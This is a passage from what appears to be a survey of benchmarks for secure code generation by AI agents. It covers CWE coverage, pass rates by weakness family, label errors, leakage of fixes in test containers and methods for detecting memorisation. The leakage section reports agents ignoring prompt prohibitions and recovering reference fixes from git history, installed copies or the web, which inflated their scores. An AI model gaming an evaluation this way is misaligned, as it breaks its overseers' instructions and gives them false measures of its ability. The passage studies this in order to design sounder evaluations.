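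Zhao and colleagues put each CWE in only one group. Their tasks cover nine of the ten OWASP categories, but 24 of their 79 CWEs fit no OWASP category and went into extra groups. One of these groups holds timing leaks like the one in Django's `verify_password()`. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had the same difficulty with 71 of CWE-bench's 185 CWEs, including most of those that concern memory errors. One task is enough to cover a category, and a benchmark could cover all ten without testing for out-of-bounds writes, which are near the top of both MITRE lists.

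### How the benchmarks compare

The CWE counts below come from Zhao and colleagues, except for LSCBench. The other figures come from Wu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Tasks | CWEs | Of the Top 25 | Of the KEV ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asleep at the Keyboard* | 71 | 18 | 13 | 7 |
| SALLM | 100 | 45 | 11 | 6 |
| CWEval | 119 | 31 | 10 | 5 |
| SeCodePLT (early version) | 1,345 | 27 | 13 | 5 |
| BaxBench | 392 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
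| A.S.E | 120 | not given | 4 | 3 |
| SecureVibeBench | 105 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| SusVibes | 186 | 79 | 16 | 6 |
| LSCBench | 450 | 24 | 21 | 8 |

Such counts are not firm. Both figures for *Asleep at the Keyboard*, for instance, are lower than the ones that Nie and colleagues give.

SusVibes covers by far the most CWEs but only 16 of the Top 25, while LSCBench covers 21 of them with less than a third as many CWEs overall. Six of the nine Top 25 weaknesses that SusVibes lacks concern memory errors, which is natural for a Python benchmark. The other three do occur in Python programs: unrestricted file upload, missing authorization and unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker controls.

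Wu and colleagues designed LSCBench to have a high share, accepting a public CVE only if its weakness was on MITRE's list. This filter also excluded other weaknesses. Their experts listed race conditions among the most severe weaknesses for Go and C, and template injection among those for Python, JavaScript and PHP, but no LSCBench scenario covers either. Arguably, SusVibes covers a wider range of weaknesses, while LSCBench better covers the ones that people report most.

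### Breadth and depth

A benchmark that covers many weakness types may have very few tasks for each. The 186 tasks in SusVibes have about 200 CWE labels in total, an average of 2.5 per type. LSCBench averages about six scenarios per type, but path traversal has 18 and three types have only one.

With so few tasks per weakness type, small changes to a benchmark can remove whole types. When Compagna excluded the 21 infeasible tasks from the preprint version of SusVibes, the number of CWEs fell from 77 to 72. The five lost included command injection and code injection, both on the Top 25. All five are in the conference version, for which Zhao and colleagues rewrote many narrow tests.

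The League's OWASP results from April 2026 are just as uneven. Injection accounted for 70 of the 179 tasks, and the 13 agent-model pairs wrote working, secure code for an average of 5.9% of those 70. They averaged 9.0% across all tasks, which implies about 11% on the tasks outside injection. Seventy tasks are enough to make this reasonable evidence that these agents did worse on SusVibes's injection tasks than on the rest.

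Two categories had a score of zero for every pair: security misconfiguration, with three tasks, and logging and alerting failures, with five. Compagna calls these results preliminary. Thirteen failures on each task may look like a lot of evidence, but the agents tended to fail on the same tasks. Across the whole benchmark, 120 of the 179 tasks had no secure solution from any pair. The chance that three tasks picked at random would all be among those 120 is

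$$\frac{120}{179} \times \frac{119}{178} \times \frac{118}{177} \approx 0.30$$

For five tasks it is about 0.13. The two zeros could easily occur even if these categories were no harder than the others.

### Results by weakness family

Wu and colleagues sort LSCBench's 24 CWEs into eight families of their own, according to what a defence has to do. Each scenario has three tasks and six models attempted each task, so every scenario contributes 18 attempts:

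| Family | Scenarios | Attempts | Working and secure | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 432 | 148 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 432 | 105 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 720 | 172 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | 7 | 126 | 24 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 432 | 79 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 288 | 42 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 126 | 3 | 2.4% |
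| Information exposure | 8 | 144 | 1 | 0.7% |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses, such as a page that only the server can reach. In information exposure, a program reveals data it should withhold. Preventing either one depends on a policy that isn't in the specification, whereas a memory-safety check is usually part of writing the code well.

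The last two rates come from four successes in 270 attempts. Three models each wrote one secure solution to a request forgery task, and one model wrote one for information exposure. This is strong evidence that the models rarely secure these 15 scenarios, but weaker evidence about the two weaknesses in general, because all 270 attempts concern the same 15 vulnerabilities. If the benchmark had one more request forgery scenario, and every model secured it at every size, that family's rate would rise from 3 in 126 to 21 in 144, or 14.6%, level with input validation.

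The families also combine weakness types with very different results. Within injection, the models produced working, secure code in 34.7% of attempts for OS command injection but only 4.9% for code injection. Within memory safety, the rate was 61.1% for use after free, which has only three scenarios, and 13.9% for memory buffer bounds, which has only two.

How a benchmark groups its tasks affects which weaknesses look difficult. OWASP counts path traversal, request forgery and information exposure as broken access control, along with missing permission checks. Under that grouping, LSCBench's access control scenarios would have a combined pass rate of about 15%, which would hide both the 23.1% for path traversal and the near-zero rates for the other two. Results for injection are slightly better than average on LSCBench but worse than average in the League, where the group also includes general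 input validation. The two benchmarks also differ in models and languages, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that agents are good or bad at avoiding injection.

### Language and weakness type

LSCBench's results also vary by language, from 30.0% for C to 10.4% for PHP. The scenarios for each language cover a different mix of weaknesses, so this gap doesn't show that models write safer code in C. Of the 23 C scenarios, 17 concern memory safety, the family with the best results. Java has no memory safety scenarios, but it has four of the seven on request forgery. All four scenarios on cross-site request forgery are in PHP, so the low rate for that weakness (8.3%) could be due to the weakness, the language or both.

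The published figures allow a rough check of how much the mix matters. The last column below gives every scenario the average rate for its CWE across all languages, then averages these rates within each language:

| Language | Scenarios | Joint pass rate | Expected from the mix of CWEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 23 | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| Python | 22 | 29.8% | 19.5% |
| JavaScript | 22 | 27.3% | 21.4% |
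| C++ | 6 | 19.4% | 24.2% |
| Java | 35 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Go | 20 | 13.9% | 20.8% |
| PHP | 22 | 10.4% | 17.0% |

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between languages to the weakness types. This explanation fits C and Java, although the match for C is partly automatic because most of the memory-safety scenarios behind the averages are in C. It doesn't explain the gap between Python and PHP. Their mixes of weakness types predict rates less than three percentage points apart, but the actual rates differ by 19 points. The languages themselves or a few unusual scenarios may be responsible. With 22 scenarios, changing the outcome of every attempt on about two of them would move a rate by ten percentage points.

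Java also differs in that all its scenarios come from company code, while those in the other languages come from public CVEs. Comparing Java with any other language therefore also compares private code with public code.

### Missing and wrong labels

All these figures depend on the CWE labels in vulnerability databases, which are often vague or wrong. When screening CVE records for the 2025 list, MITRE flagged 9,468 of them (24%) because the label was too abstract or didn't match the description. Not all of these labels were wrong, but the organisations that had published the records confirmed or corrected only 26% of the flagged labels. One organisation often labelled a record with both a specific weakness and its parent. The ranking formula counts every label, so broad weaknesses ranked higher until MITRE removed the parent labels.

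Some records have no usable label. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) typically picks from the simplified set of 130 weaknesses and marks anything else "NVD-CWE-Other", or "NVD-CWE-noinfo" if it lacks the information to decide. A rare weakness can therefore end up with only a placeholder label. Zhao and colleagues used MITRE's records and GitHub's security advisories to replace placeholders and correct a few labels, but about four of the 186 tasks still have no specific type. Compagna also changed a few labels.

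A labeling error matters most in a small category. If one of the three misconfiguration tasks had the wrong label, the category would lose a third of its evidence. Labels can also determine which tasks exist. Wu and colleagues filtered public CVEs by label, so a vulnerability with a placeholder label could not enter LSCBench, even if its true weakness was on the Top 25.

### Weaknesses that tests rarely reach

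The League has no results for software supply chain failures, one of OWASP's ten categories. These include depending on a library that has a known vulnerability or that nobody maintains. SusVibes consists of fixes to a project's own code, so it has no such tasks. They are also hard to include in the usual format, because the benchmark maker installs the libraries in advance. In LSCBench, the agent has no network access, so it can't download a different version of a library.

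Executable tests can detect some of these failures if the benchmark's maker designs tasks around them. CWE-bench, a repair benchmark, has 18 tasks on supply chains and data integrity, including weakness types for unmaintained and vulnerable components. These tasks were among the easiest for the agents, and GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 77.8% on them.

Other weaknesses can't be detected by attacking the code. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues place 262 of the 956 active CWEs outside their ten classes. The largest group, 115 entries, covers code-quality problems such as dead code and missing documentation, which don't make a program exploitable by themselves. Another 102 concern hardware design. Smaller groups include misleading user interfaces, where the harm depends on what a person notices, and entries too general to test. A benchmark of secure code generation could not reasonably cover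 most of these 262, so the share of all 956 CWEs it covers understates its coverage of the relevant ones.

### Averages over an uneven mix

A benchmark's overall score is a weighted average. If a share $w_k$ of the tasks belongs to family *k*, and the joint pass rate there is $r_k$, the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

For the six models on LSCBench, *R* is 21.3%. Request forgery and information exposure make up 10% of the tasks. If they made up 30% and the models' results on each family stayed the same, *R* would fall to 16.9%.

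Averaging over categories instead of tasks doesn't solve the problem. Codex with GPT-5.4 had a joint pass rate of 17.3% over the League's tasks but averaged 13.6% over its OWASP categories. The category average gives three misconfiguration tasks the same weight as 70 injection tasks. It would be about 17.5% without the two categories in which every agent scored zero.

Readers can use an overall score to compare agents that attempted the same tasks, as long as the gap is larger than chance would produce. The score doesn't measure how often an agent's code is secure in everyday use, where the mix of weaknesses is different and usually unknown. The ranking of agents may also depend on the mix. Claude Fable 5 leads LSCBench with 113 working, secure solutions to GPT-5.6 Sol's 111, but 36 of Claude's are in Java, compared with 17 of GPT's. In the other six languages, GPT-5.6 Sol leads, with 27%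 of its solutions working and secure, compared with 22% of Claude's.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class of weakness rather than as one number. On CWE-bench, where each class has 17 to 40 tasks, each of the four best agents leads or ties for the lead in at least one class. Separate results show such differences, but each is based on fewer tasks, so in a class with 20 tasks, one more success raises an agent's rate by five percentage points.

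## Can the answer be found in the test environment?

In several benchmarks, the agent can find the answer because the container that holds the task also holds the fix. Benchmark makers usually start from a copy of the whole project, which contains much more than the source files the agent needs. This environment leakage makes the test unrealistic, since a developer adding a feature can't look up how the project will later fix it. CAISI, the AI evaluation centre of the US standards agency NIST, calls it solution contamination and notes that it can affect even tasks newer than the model.

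### Where the fix can remain

The most obvious place to find the answer is the project's history, which can include the commit that fixed the vulnerability. A container can also hold an installed copy of the project that already has the fix. In a SusVibes task from the template library Mako, Compagna found that an agent's solution matched such a copy character for character, including a comment citing an issue number. If the container has network access, the agent can also reach the public site that hosts the project.

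Evaluators sometimes leave the answer in the test environment themselves. In an early version of their repair harness, Le and colleagues kept the developers' fix in a directory that the agent could read. CAISI found a solution in a configuration file of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

Compagna calls using such material cheating because the instructions forbid it, but the benchmark is at fault for supplying it. Le and colleagues describe the recurrence of an old bug in bluemonday, a Go library that cleans untrusted HTML. The agent looked up the earlier fix in the project's history and applied the same change. Le and colleagues note that a developer would have done the same.

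The fault is common. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets that researchers use to evaluate repairs. Three contain no full projects. Of the other ten, six keep the projects' complete history, three remove part of it and one removes it properly. None of them blocks network access at the container level.

### How much leakage raises scores

Zhao and colleagues measured joint pass rates between 3.8% and 12.9% for the twelve agents in the conference version of SusVibes. When Compagna ran Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-agent on the 200 tasks of the first version, the joint pass rate was 64.0%. He gives 67.0% in another table and doesn't explain the difference. In 163 of the 200 tasks, he confirmed that the agent had used the project's history to reconstruct the fix. When he counted those tasks as failures, the joint pass rate fell to 1.5% and the functional pass rate fell from 77.0% to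 12.5%.

These percentages imply that 129 of the 163 leaked solutions worked, and that 125 of those 129 were also secure. Only three of the 25 working solutions without confirmed leakage were secure.

Compagna then examined the three entries with the highest joint pass rates on the public SusVibes leaderboard, all of which used the harness OpenHands. The last column below is calculated from his figures and leaves out the tasks with confirmed leakage:

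| Agent and model | Confirmed cases, of 200 | Joint rate, original | Joint rate, adjusted | Secure share of the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 163 | 64.0% | 1.5% | 3 of 37 (8.1%) |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 142 | 48.0% | 1.5% | 3 of 58 (5.2%) |
| OpenHands, GLM-5 | 93 | 40.5% | 5.5% | 11 of 107 (10.3%) |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 36.5% | 5.0% | 10 of 101 (9.9%) |

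The Qwen entry went from first of the three to last.

Scores this far above the earlier range invite an investigation, but a smaller leak could easily go unnoticed. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of general coding tasks, reports that many of its containers still held the history after the starting point, including the fixes. It compares eight models on the same 300 tasks in the same harness before and after that history was removed. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0, and no model scored higher than before. A two-point drop in a single model could be chance, but if the removal had made no difference and rises and falls were equally likely, all eight models would avoid a rise only about once in 256 times (ignoring ties).

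CAISI found far fewer cases in its own older logs. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair ordinary bugs, it found that OpenAI's o3 had read a newer version of the code for two solutions across 498 tasks. It found no such cases for four other models, but warns that its search may have missed some. In Compagna's early runs, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in Cursor. A leak can therefore change some agents' scores greatly without affecting others, and a benchmark that gave sound results with older models may not do so with newer ones.

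### What a leakage-adjusted score means

The adjusted score is easy to mistake for an estimate of what the agent would have achieved without the leak. Let *L* be 1 for a task with confirmed leakage and 0 otherwise, with *F* and *S* as before. Then:

$$\text{adjusted joint pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\, S_i\,(1 - L_i)$$

Endor Labs counts a confirmed case of leakage as a failure and keeps it in the denominator, removing only tasks with overly strict tests. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 had 163 confirmed cases, so it could have scored at most 37 out of 200, or 18.5%. Its 1.5% score is the share of tasks on which it produced a working, secure solution with no confirmed leakage. The score doesn't measure how the agent would have done on the 163 tasks with confirmed leakage if it had been forced to write its own code.

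Endor Labs has also used a second measure, which it calls the honest-attempt score, when comparing Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Fable 5. It removes confirmed cases from the denominator too:

$$\text{honest-attempt score} = \frac{\sum_i F_i\, S_i\,(1 - L_i)}{\sum_i (1 - L_i)}$$

The last column of the table above uses this formula. It gives SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 8.1% instead of 1.5%, but this is based on three successes in 37 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 22%. The remaining tasks are also not a random sample. If an agent tends to look for the fix when a task is hard, the remaining tasks will be easier than average and the score will be too high. Endor Labs reports how often each model uses the fix separately, because this measure doesn't penalise a model for doing so more often.

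A new run under stricter conditions is better evidence. Compagna repeated the test of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and Cursor with cleaned workspaces and a stricter prompt, but lists no such run for SWE-agent. In June he scored the same two runs again, after correcting how he counted security tests and searching for more kinds of contamination:

| Claude Opus 4.6 in | Run and scoring | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
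|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | First run, original score | 77.0% | 64.0% |
| SWE-agent | First run, adjusted | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Claude Code | First run, original score | 87.0% | 45.5% |
| Claude Code | Rerun, April scoring | 81.0% | 8.4% |
| Claude Code | Rerun, June scoring | 78.2% | 10.6% |
| Cursor | Rerun, April scoring | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Cursor | Rerun, June scoring | 84.9% | 11.2% |

The reruns cover the 179 tasks with fair tests, while the first runs cover all 200. In Claude Code, the functional pass rate fell by only six points between the first run and the rerun, while the joint pass rate fell by 37 points. The model could evidently write working code for most tasks without help, so the leak mainly raised its security score. The adjusted functional pass rate of 12.5% therefore far underestimates the model's ability, and the 1.5% joint rate is probably too low as well. A joint rate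 closer to 8–11% seems more likely, though SWE-agent might do better or worse than the other two harnesses.

The reruns don't completely isolate the effect of leakage. In Cursor, where Compagna saw no leakage with this model, an early run had a functional pass rate of 40.5%, less than half that of the rerun, so something else must have changed as well. The June audit also confirmed 11 cases in the Claude Code rerun that involved project history or the web, and these count as failures in the 10.6%. Without them, the rate would be about 11.3% (19 of 168, if all 11 were among the scored tasks), almost the same as Cursor's.

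### Why removing the fix works better than forbidding its use

The original SusVibes prompt already prohibited agents from inspecting project history they hadn't created, but the 163 cases occurred anyway. Compagna later replaced that rule with a detailed list of prohibited methods and a warning that an automated check would detect them. Confirmed use of project history became rare, though Endor Labs found one case in a run of Claude Fable 5. Because Compagna had also started cleaning the workspaces, the decline can't be attributed to the prompt alone. In the related field of hacking challenges, Kouremetis (2026) tested instructions by themselves in *Every Model Cheats* and found that the strictest version reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

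A rule also has to anticipate every place where the fix might be. The new prompt prohibited using project history, the web, or "any other method of recovering an existing fix", but the agent in the Mako task still used the installed copy. Deleting that copy would have prevented this without relying on the agent to interpret the rule correctly.

If some models follow a prohibition and others ignore it, the scores also partly reflect obedience, as CAISI warns. The evaluator can correct for this only by finding the violations, and some go unnoticed. In his April report, Compagna kept runs made under the original prompt only if he had observed no cheating in them. The June audit then confirmed 24 cases of cheating involving project history or the web in one of these runs, by Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

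After Compagna restricted access to project history but left the network open, some agents found fixes online. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 4 of 200 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Cursor did so on up to 28.5% of tasks. Le and colleagues likewise stress that blocking only the history or only the web is not enough.

By June, most of the contamination Compagna confirmed no longer came from the environment. Of 182 cases across the League, 137 came from memorisation, six involved fixed copies in the workspace, and the other 39 came from project history or the web.

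### Published safeguards

LSCBench has some of the most thorough published precautions. Wu and colleagues remove the project's history, its compiled programs, installed copies of its code and any package caches that might contain the original. They then flatten the container image, which is normally stored in layers, so that nobody can recover deleted files from an earlier layer. They keep the libraries the project needs to run. They do all this before the final check of the vulnerable and fixed versions, so if the cleaning breaks the build, the scenario fails the check and no agent loses points for it.

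The agent has no network access, and its container never holds the hidden tests or the reference patch. When the agent stops, the harness copies only the files the agent was allowed to edit into a second container, which rebuilds the project and runs the tests. Changes the agent makes to anything else don't affect grading.

Wu and colleagues call the resulting tasks "hack-free". Their experts reviewed 120 attempts, but all of them were failures, so the review could not have found a success that came from a leftover copy of the answer. A large leak still seems unlikely, because the best joint pass rate was 25.1%, well below the rates that leakage produced on SusVibes.

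Le and colleagues recommend that evaluators never place the reference solution in the agent's container and that they automate the cleaning. They also propose a checklist of what every evaluation report should disclose:

1. the exact prompts, including any instructions for particular tasks
2. the agent's tools and how much of the network they can reach
3. where the source code came from and how the evaluators cleaned it
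4. which tests decide whether a solution counts as correct
5. an analysis of the failed cases, sorted by cause

The second and third items would let a reader judge the risk of leakage before looking at any scores. CAISI lacked this information for SWE-bench Verified and had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to discover that they, unlike CAISI, were not allowing internet access.

CAISI advises evaluators to share transcripts, also called trajectories. The SWE-bench leaderboard publishes them, so after someone discovered that project history could reveal the fixes, others could check how much this had affected existing entries. Evaluators who need to keep some tasks secret can share transcripts for a representative sample.

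CAISI wants benchmark makers to provide reference solutions in a standard format, because it found that its automated reviewer identified shortcuts more reliably when the reviewer had the intended solution for comparison. To keep these solutions from leaking, CAISI suggests sharing them only on request or making them harder to collect automatically. These measures offer limited protection to benchmarks built from historical fixes, because those fixes are already public.

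### What removal costs in realism

Developers normally have a project's earlier history, which can help them understand the code. *Claw-SWE-Bench* keeps this history and removes only the commits after the starting point. Removing only later commits isn't enough for SusVibes, where the benchmark maker deleted an existing feature. The earlier history still contains the vulnerable version of that feature, which an agent could restore to pass the functional tests. SecureVibeBench avoids this problem because its tasks start before the developer wrote the relevant code.

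It is unclear how much an agent loses without the earlier history. *HAFixAgent* (2025) tested a repair agent with and without information from project history. When a Qwen model was given each bug's exact location, history raised its success rate on a set of Python bugs from 15.5% to 23.0%. With only an automatic estimate of the location, it did slightly worse with history (14.1%) than without (15.0%). With estimated locations on a set of Java bugs, history still raised the rate from 10.5% to 17.5%, but this was the only significant gain among six combinations of model and bug collection. Removing history therefore often seems to reduce repair success only slightly. Writing a missing feature might depend on history more or less than repair does.

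Cutting off the network also prevents legitimate uses of it. In CAISI's evaluations, agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. A benchmark maker can install the necessary packages in advance, as Wu and colleagues do, but agents still can't read online documentation. Wu and colleagues list using the wrong API version among DeepSeek-V4-Pro's typical failures, and access to documentation might have prevented some of these. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, while its cybersecurity evaluations allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

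## How is memorisation detected?

Cleaning the container removes a fix that the agent could look up, but not one that the model learned in training. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so researchers look for indirect signs of memorisation, all of which can have other causes. They compare scores on old and new tasks, measure how well a model predicts the original code, change the code to see whether the score falls, or search an agent's messages for facts it could not have found in the task.

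Most of this research concerns models that detect or repair flawed code, and hardly any tests whether models write new code securely. The difference matters because remembering a project's old code can help with one task and hurt with another.

### Scores on older and newer vulnerabilities

If a vulnerability became public after a model's training cutoff, the model should not have memorised it. A model that does much better on older vulnerabilities may therefore have memorised them.

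Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, apply this idea to detection. Their benchmark has about 30,600 Java methods, the functions that make up a Java program, and a model has to say whether each one is vulnerable. The score, F1, combines precision *P* (the share of flagged methods that are vulnerable) with recall *R* (the share of vulnerable methods that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

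The date test uses CVEs published from July 2023 onwards. To limit costs, Szolnoki and Antal gave eight models a fixed sample of 200 methods. They compare each model's score on the whole sample with its score on the methods whose CVEs appeared after its cutoff:

| Model | Training cutoff | F1, whole sample | F1, after cutoff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
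| CodeLlama-13B | July 2023 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | September 2024 | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | June 2024 | 0.152 | 0.213 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | September 2024 | 0.138 | 0.186 |

Memorisation should make the last column lower, but it is lower only for DeepSeek-v3. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older vulnerabilities are simply harder. (They also write that all four of the strongest models improved on the newer ones, which is wrong for DeepSeek-v3.)

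The comparison could easily miss memorisation, because the whole sample includes the newer methods. In the full test set, 88% of the methods are newer than GPT-4o's cutoff. If the sample is similar, GPT-4o's two scores come mostly from the same methods, and memorisation of the other 12% would barely affect the difference between them. For Claude Sonnet 4, only about 80 of the 200 methods would be newer than the cutoff, too few to give much weight to a difference of 0.036.

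F1 also depends on the share of methods that are vulnerable. A model that flags everything scores 0.33 if 20% of the methods are vulnerable and 0.40 if 25% are. That gap is larger than any difference in the table, so a small change in the share of vulnerable methods could explain all the differences.

The dates are uncertain too. Developers often publish a fix before the CVE entry appears, so a model may have trained on the fix for a vulnerability dated after its training cutoff. Some companies don't publish the cutoff, so evaluators have to estimate it. Even with exact dates, older and newer vulnerabilities can differ in type and difficulty, which can hide an effect of memorisation or look like one.

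### How well a model predicts the original code

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers can feed a model the original code and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The average negative log-likelihood over *T* tokens is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

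Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9. The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token is 0.12. If another model gives them 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, its average NLL is 0.83. The lower figure means the line was more predictable for the first model, possibly because its training data included the line.

A second measure, n-gram accuracy, is how often the model continues the code exactly. The researcher shows the model the code up to some point and compares the next *n* tokens it generates with the original. If the model gets all five tokens right at six out of ten starting points, its 5-gram accuracy is 60%.

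Code can also be predictable because it is common, such as a standard loop or a copyright notice, which any capable model can continue. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with similar code that the model cannot have seen. Many commercial providers also don't release the probabilities needed to calculate NLL.

*ASAD* (Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati, 2026), a study of agents that repair ordinary bugs, describes results that Ramos and colleagues obtained with both measures. By its account, the benchmark with the highest risk of memorisation was Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. Newer models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families showed much less sign of having memorised it, and their results on it were close to those on unseen code.

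In *BenchChecker*, another study of ordinary bug repair, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well likelihood identifies contaminated tasks. They used three open models trained on The Stack v2, a public collection of code, so they could check which bug fixes were in the training data. They measured each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen contaminated task above a randomly chosen clean one. Four likelihood-based methods typically scored about 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

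Likelihood methods struggle to distinguish code before a fix from code after it, partly because fixes are often tiny. In one task, the fix replaces a single `1` with the variable `right`, and the methods gave nearly the same value for both versions. Many vulnerability fixes are just as small. The simplest likelihood method was much better at detecting whether a model had trained on a project at all, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 for the Defects4J projects.

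These results show that likelihood is a poor guide to whether a particular fix was in the training data. They don't prove that likelihood fails to detect memorisation, because a model can train on a fix without memorising it, and a method that measures memorisation should then find nothing.

### Changing the code

Renaming a program's variables or rewriting its loops changes the text but not what the program does. A model should do about as well on the changed program if it works out its answer from the code, but worse if it recites a memorised one.

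Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used this idea to study eight open models on 19 datasets. The tasks include writing code, repairing bugs and detecting vulnerabilities, but not writing code that must be secure. Djiré and colleagues changed each task in steps, renaming more variables or rewording the description more heavily each time, and collected three answers per step. Their sensitivity score is the largest fall in performance from one step to the next:

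$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_k \,(m_k - m_{k+1})$$

Here *m* is the model's average performance at a given step. If performance falls from 0.90 to 0.85, then to 0.45 and then to 0.40, the sensitivity is 0.40, which is the drop from 0.85 to 0.45.

Djiré and colleagues treat high sensitivity as a possible sign of a "memorization advantage". On five of the six vulnerability datasets, sensitivity was between 0.4 and 0.8. On the sixth, CVEFixes, it was below 0.1 for every model, even though researchers have often suspected models of having trained on it. Sensitivity was also lower on Defects4J (0.2 to 0.4) than on the other repair benchmarks (0.5 to 0.8). Djiré and colleagues conclude that the models may have learned general patterns from CVEFixes and Defects4J instead of memorising the examples.

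The results for the model StarCoder allow a rough check of the method, because Djiré and colleagues list two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, as part of its training data. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, well above its scores on the other code-writing datasets, including CodeContest. The measure therefore detected the model's exposure to APPS but not to CodeContest.

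Low sensitivity can have other causes. Djiré and colleagues point out that a model that has seen many copies of an example may tolerate small changes to it while still relying on memory. A model that can't tell vulnerable code from fixed code may also show low sensitivity, because its answers are equally poor before and after the change. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, because new wording can easily confuse a model with a weak grasp of a problem.

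The two studies of Defects4J seem to disagree, perhaps because they used different models and measured different things. A model might be able to continue the original code word for word and still repair it after someone renames the variables.

#### A test with deliberate contamination

*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) offers a stronger check, because its experiments include models that certainly trained on the test. The benchmark concerns detection. It has 173 programs based on 42 memory-safety CVEs in the programming language Rust, and a model must say whether each program is vulnerable and which functions and lines are at fault. The researchers trained three small open models on the benchmark itself, going through it ten times. They then tested the models on the original programs and on versions with neutral changes, such as new names, different formatting and rewritten loops. These are the F1 scores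 for two of the models, as percentages:

| Model | Lines, original | Lines, changed | Functions, original | Functions, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, trained on the benchmark | 78.7 | 7.5 | 82.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.0 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| The same, trained on the benchmark | 69.1 | 17.7 | 71.6 | 67.4 |

The changes removed most of the advantage in finding lines. Part of the reason may be that new formatting shifts the line numbers, so a model that recites the old numbers gets them wrong. Both models could still name most of the vulnerable functions, so changing the code can disrupt a model's memory of lines but leave its memory of functions largely intact. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, also lost most of its ability to name the functions, falling from 50.0 to 18.2.

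The same neutral changes had little effect on four commercial models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Their average line score of 21.0 fell by only 0.5 points, well within the range of chance. This is good evidence that the models were not reproducing memorised line numbers on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that they had not memorised which functions were vulnerable, since that kind of memory largely survived the changes in two of the three trained models.

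#### What a large drop can mean

Two studies of ordinary code, both cited in *RUSTMIZAN*, found larger effects. In CodeMorph, changing the code lowered accuracy on code completion by 25% on average, and models produced up to 49% fewer correct patches on a changed version of Defects4J.

Drops of this size can occur without memorisation. Models, like human readers, use names and comments to work out what code is for. In RustMizan, misleading comments and names lowered the average line score of the four commercial models by about 27%, although neutral changes had barely affected it. A model can thus rely heavily on names without having memorised the program. Replacing helpful names with random ones removes useful information as well as any cue to memory.

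Kong and colleagues, who study bug repair, measure a model's score and also check whether it still produces the original patch after the code has changed. If a patch uses a variable name that no longer appears anywhere in the project, the model probably remembered the patch. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than a lower score, but the check misses a model that adapts a remembered fix to the new names.

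Liang and colleagues give a model the description of a bug without the repository and ask which file needs to change. A correct answer suggests that the model knows the project from training. But the description may mention a feature whose name points to the file, and a model can know how a project is organised without remembering the fix.

### What the model could have seen

In BenchChecker, Wu, He and colleagues check whether a model trained on a project and whether the project's code contained the fix at the time. They count the task as contaminated if both are true.

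To answer the first question, they show the model pieces of code from the project, each cut off just before a particular word, and check whether it can supply the word. They choose code that recurs within the project and words that are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability *P*₀, the chance of at least *k* successes in *n* attempts is

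$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i} (1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

Suppose a model supplies 6 of 20 words. If *P*₀ is 0.1, the chance of doing this well without having seen the project is about 1%. If *P*₀ is 0.2, it is about 20%, and the same six words prove very little. The choice matters in practice, because the best values in tests were about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java, where code is more repetitive. (The actual method also gives more weight to words that are rarer or harder to guess.)

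To answer the second question, the system checks whether the last version of the project before the training cutoff contains the fix or equivalent code, which doesn't require querying the model. For models without a published cutoff, Wu, He and colleagues assume a date three months before release.

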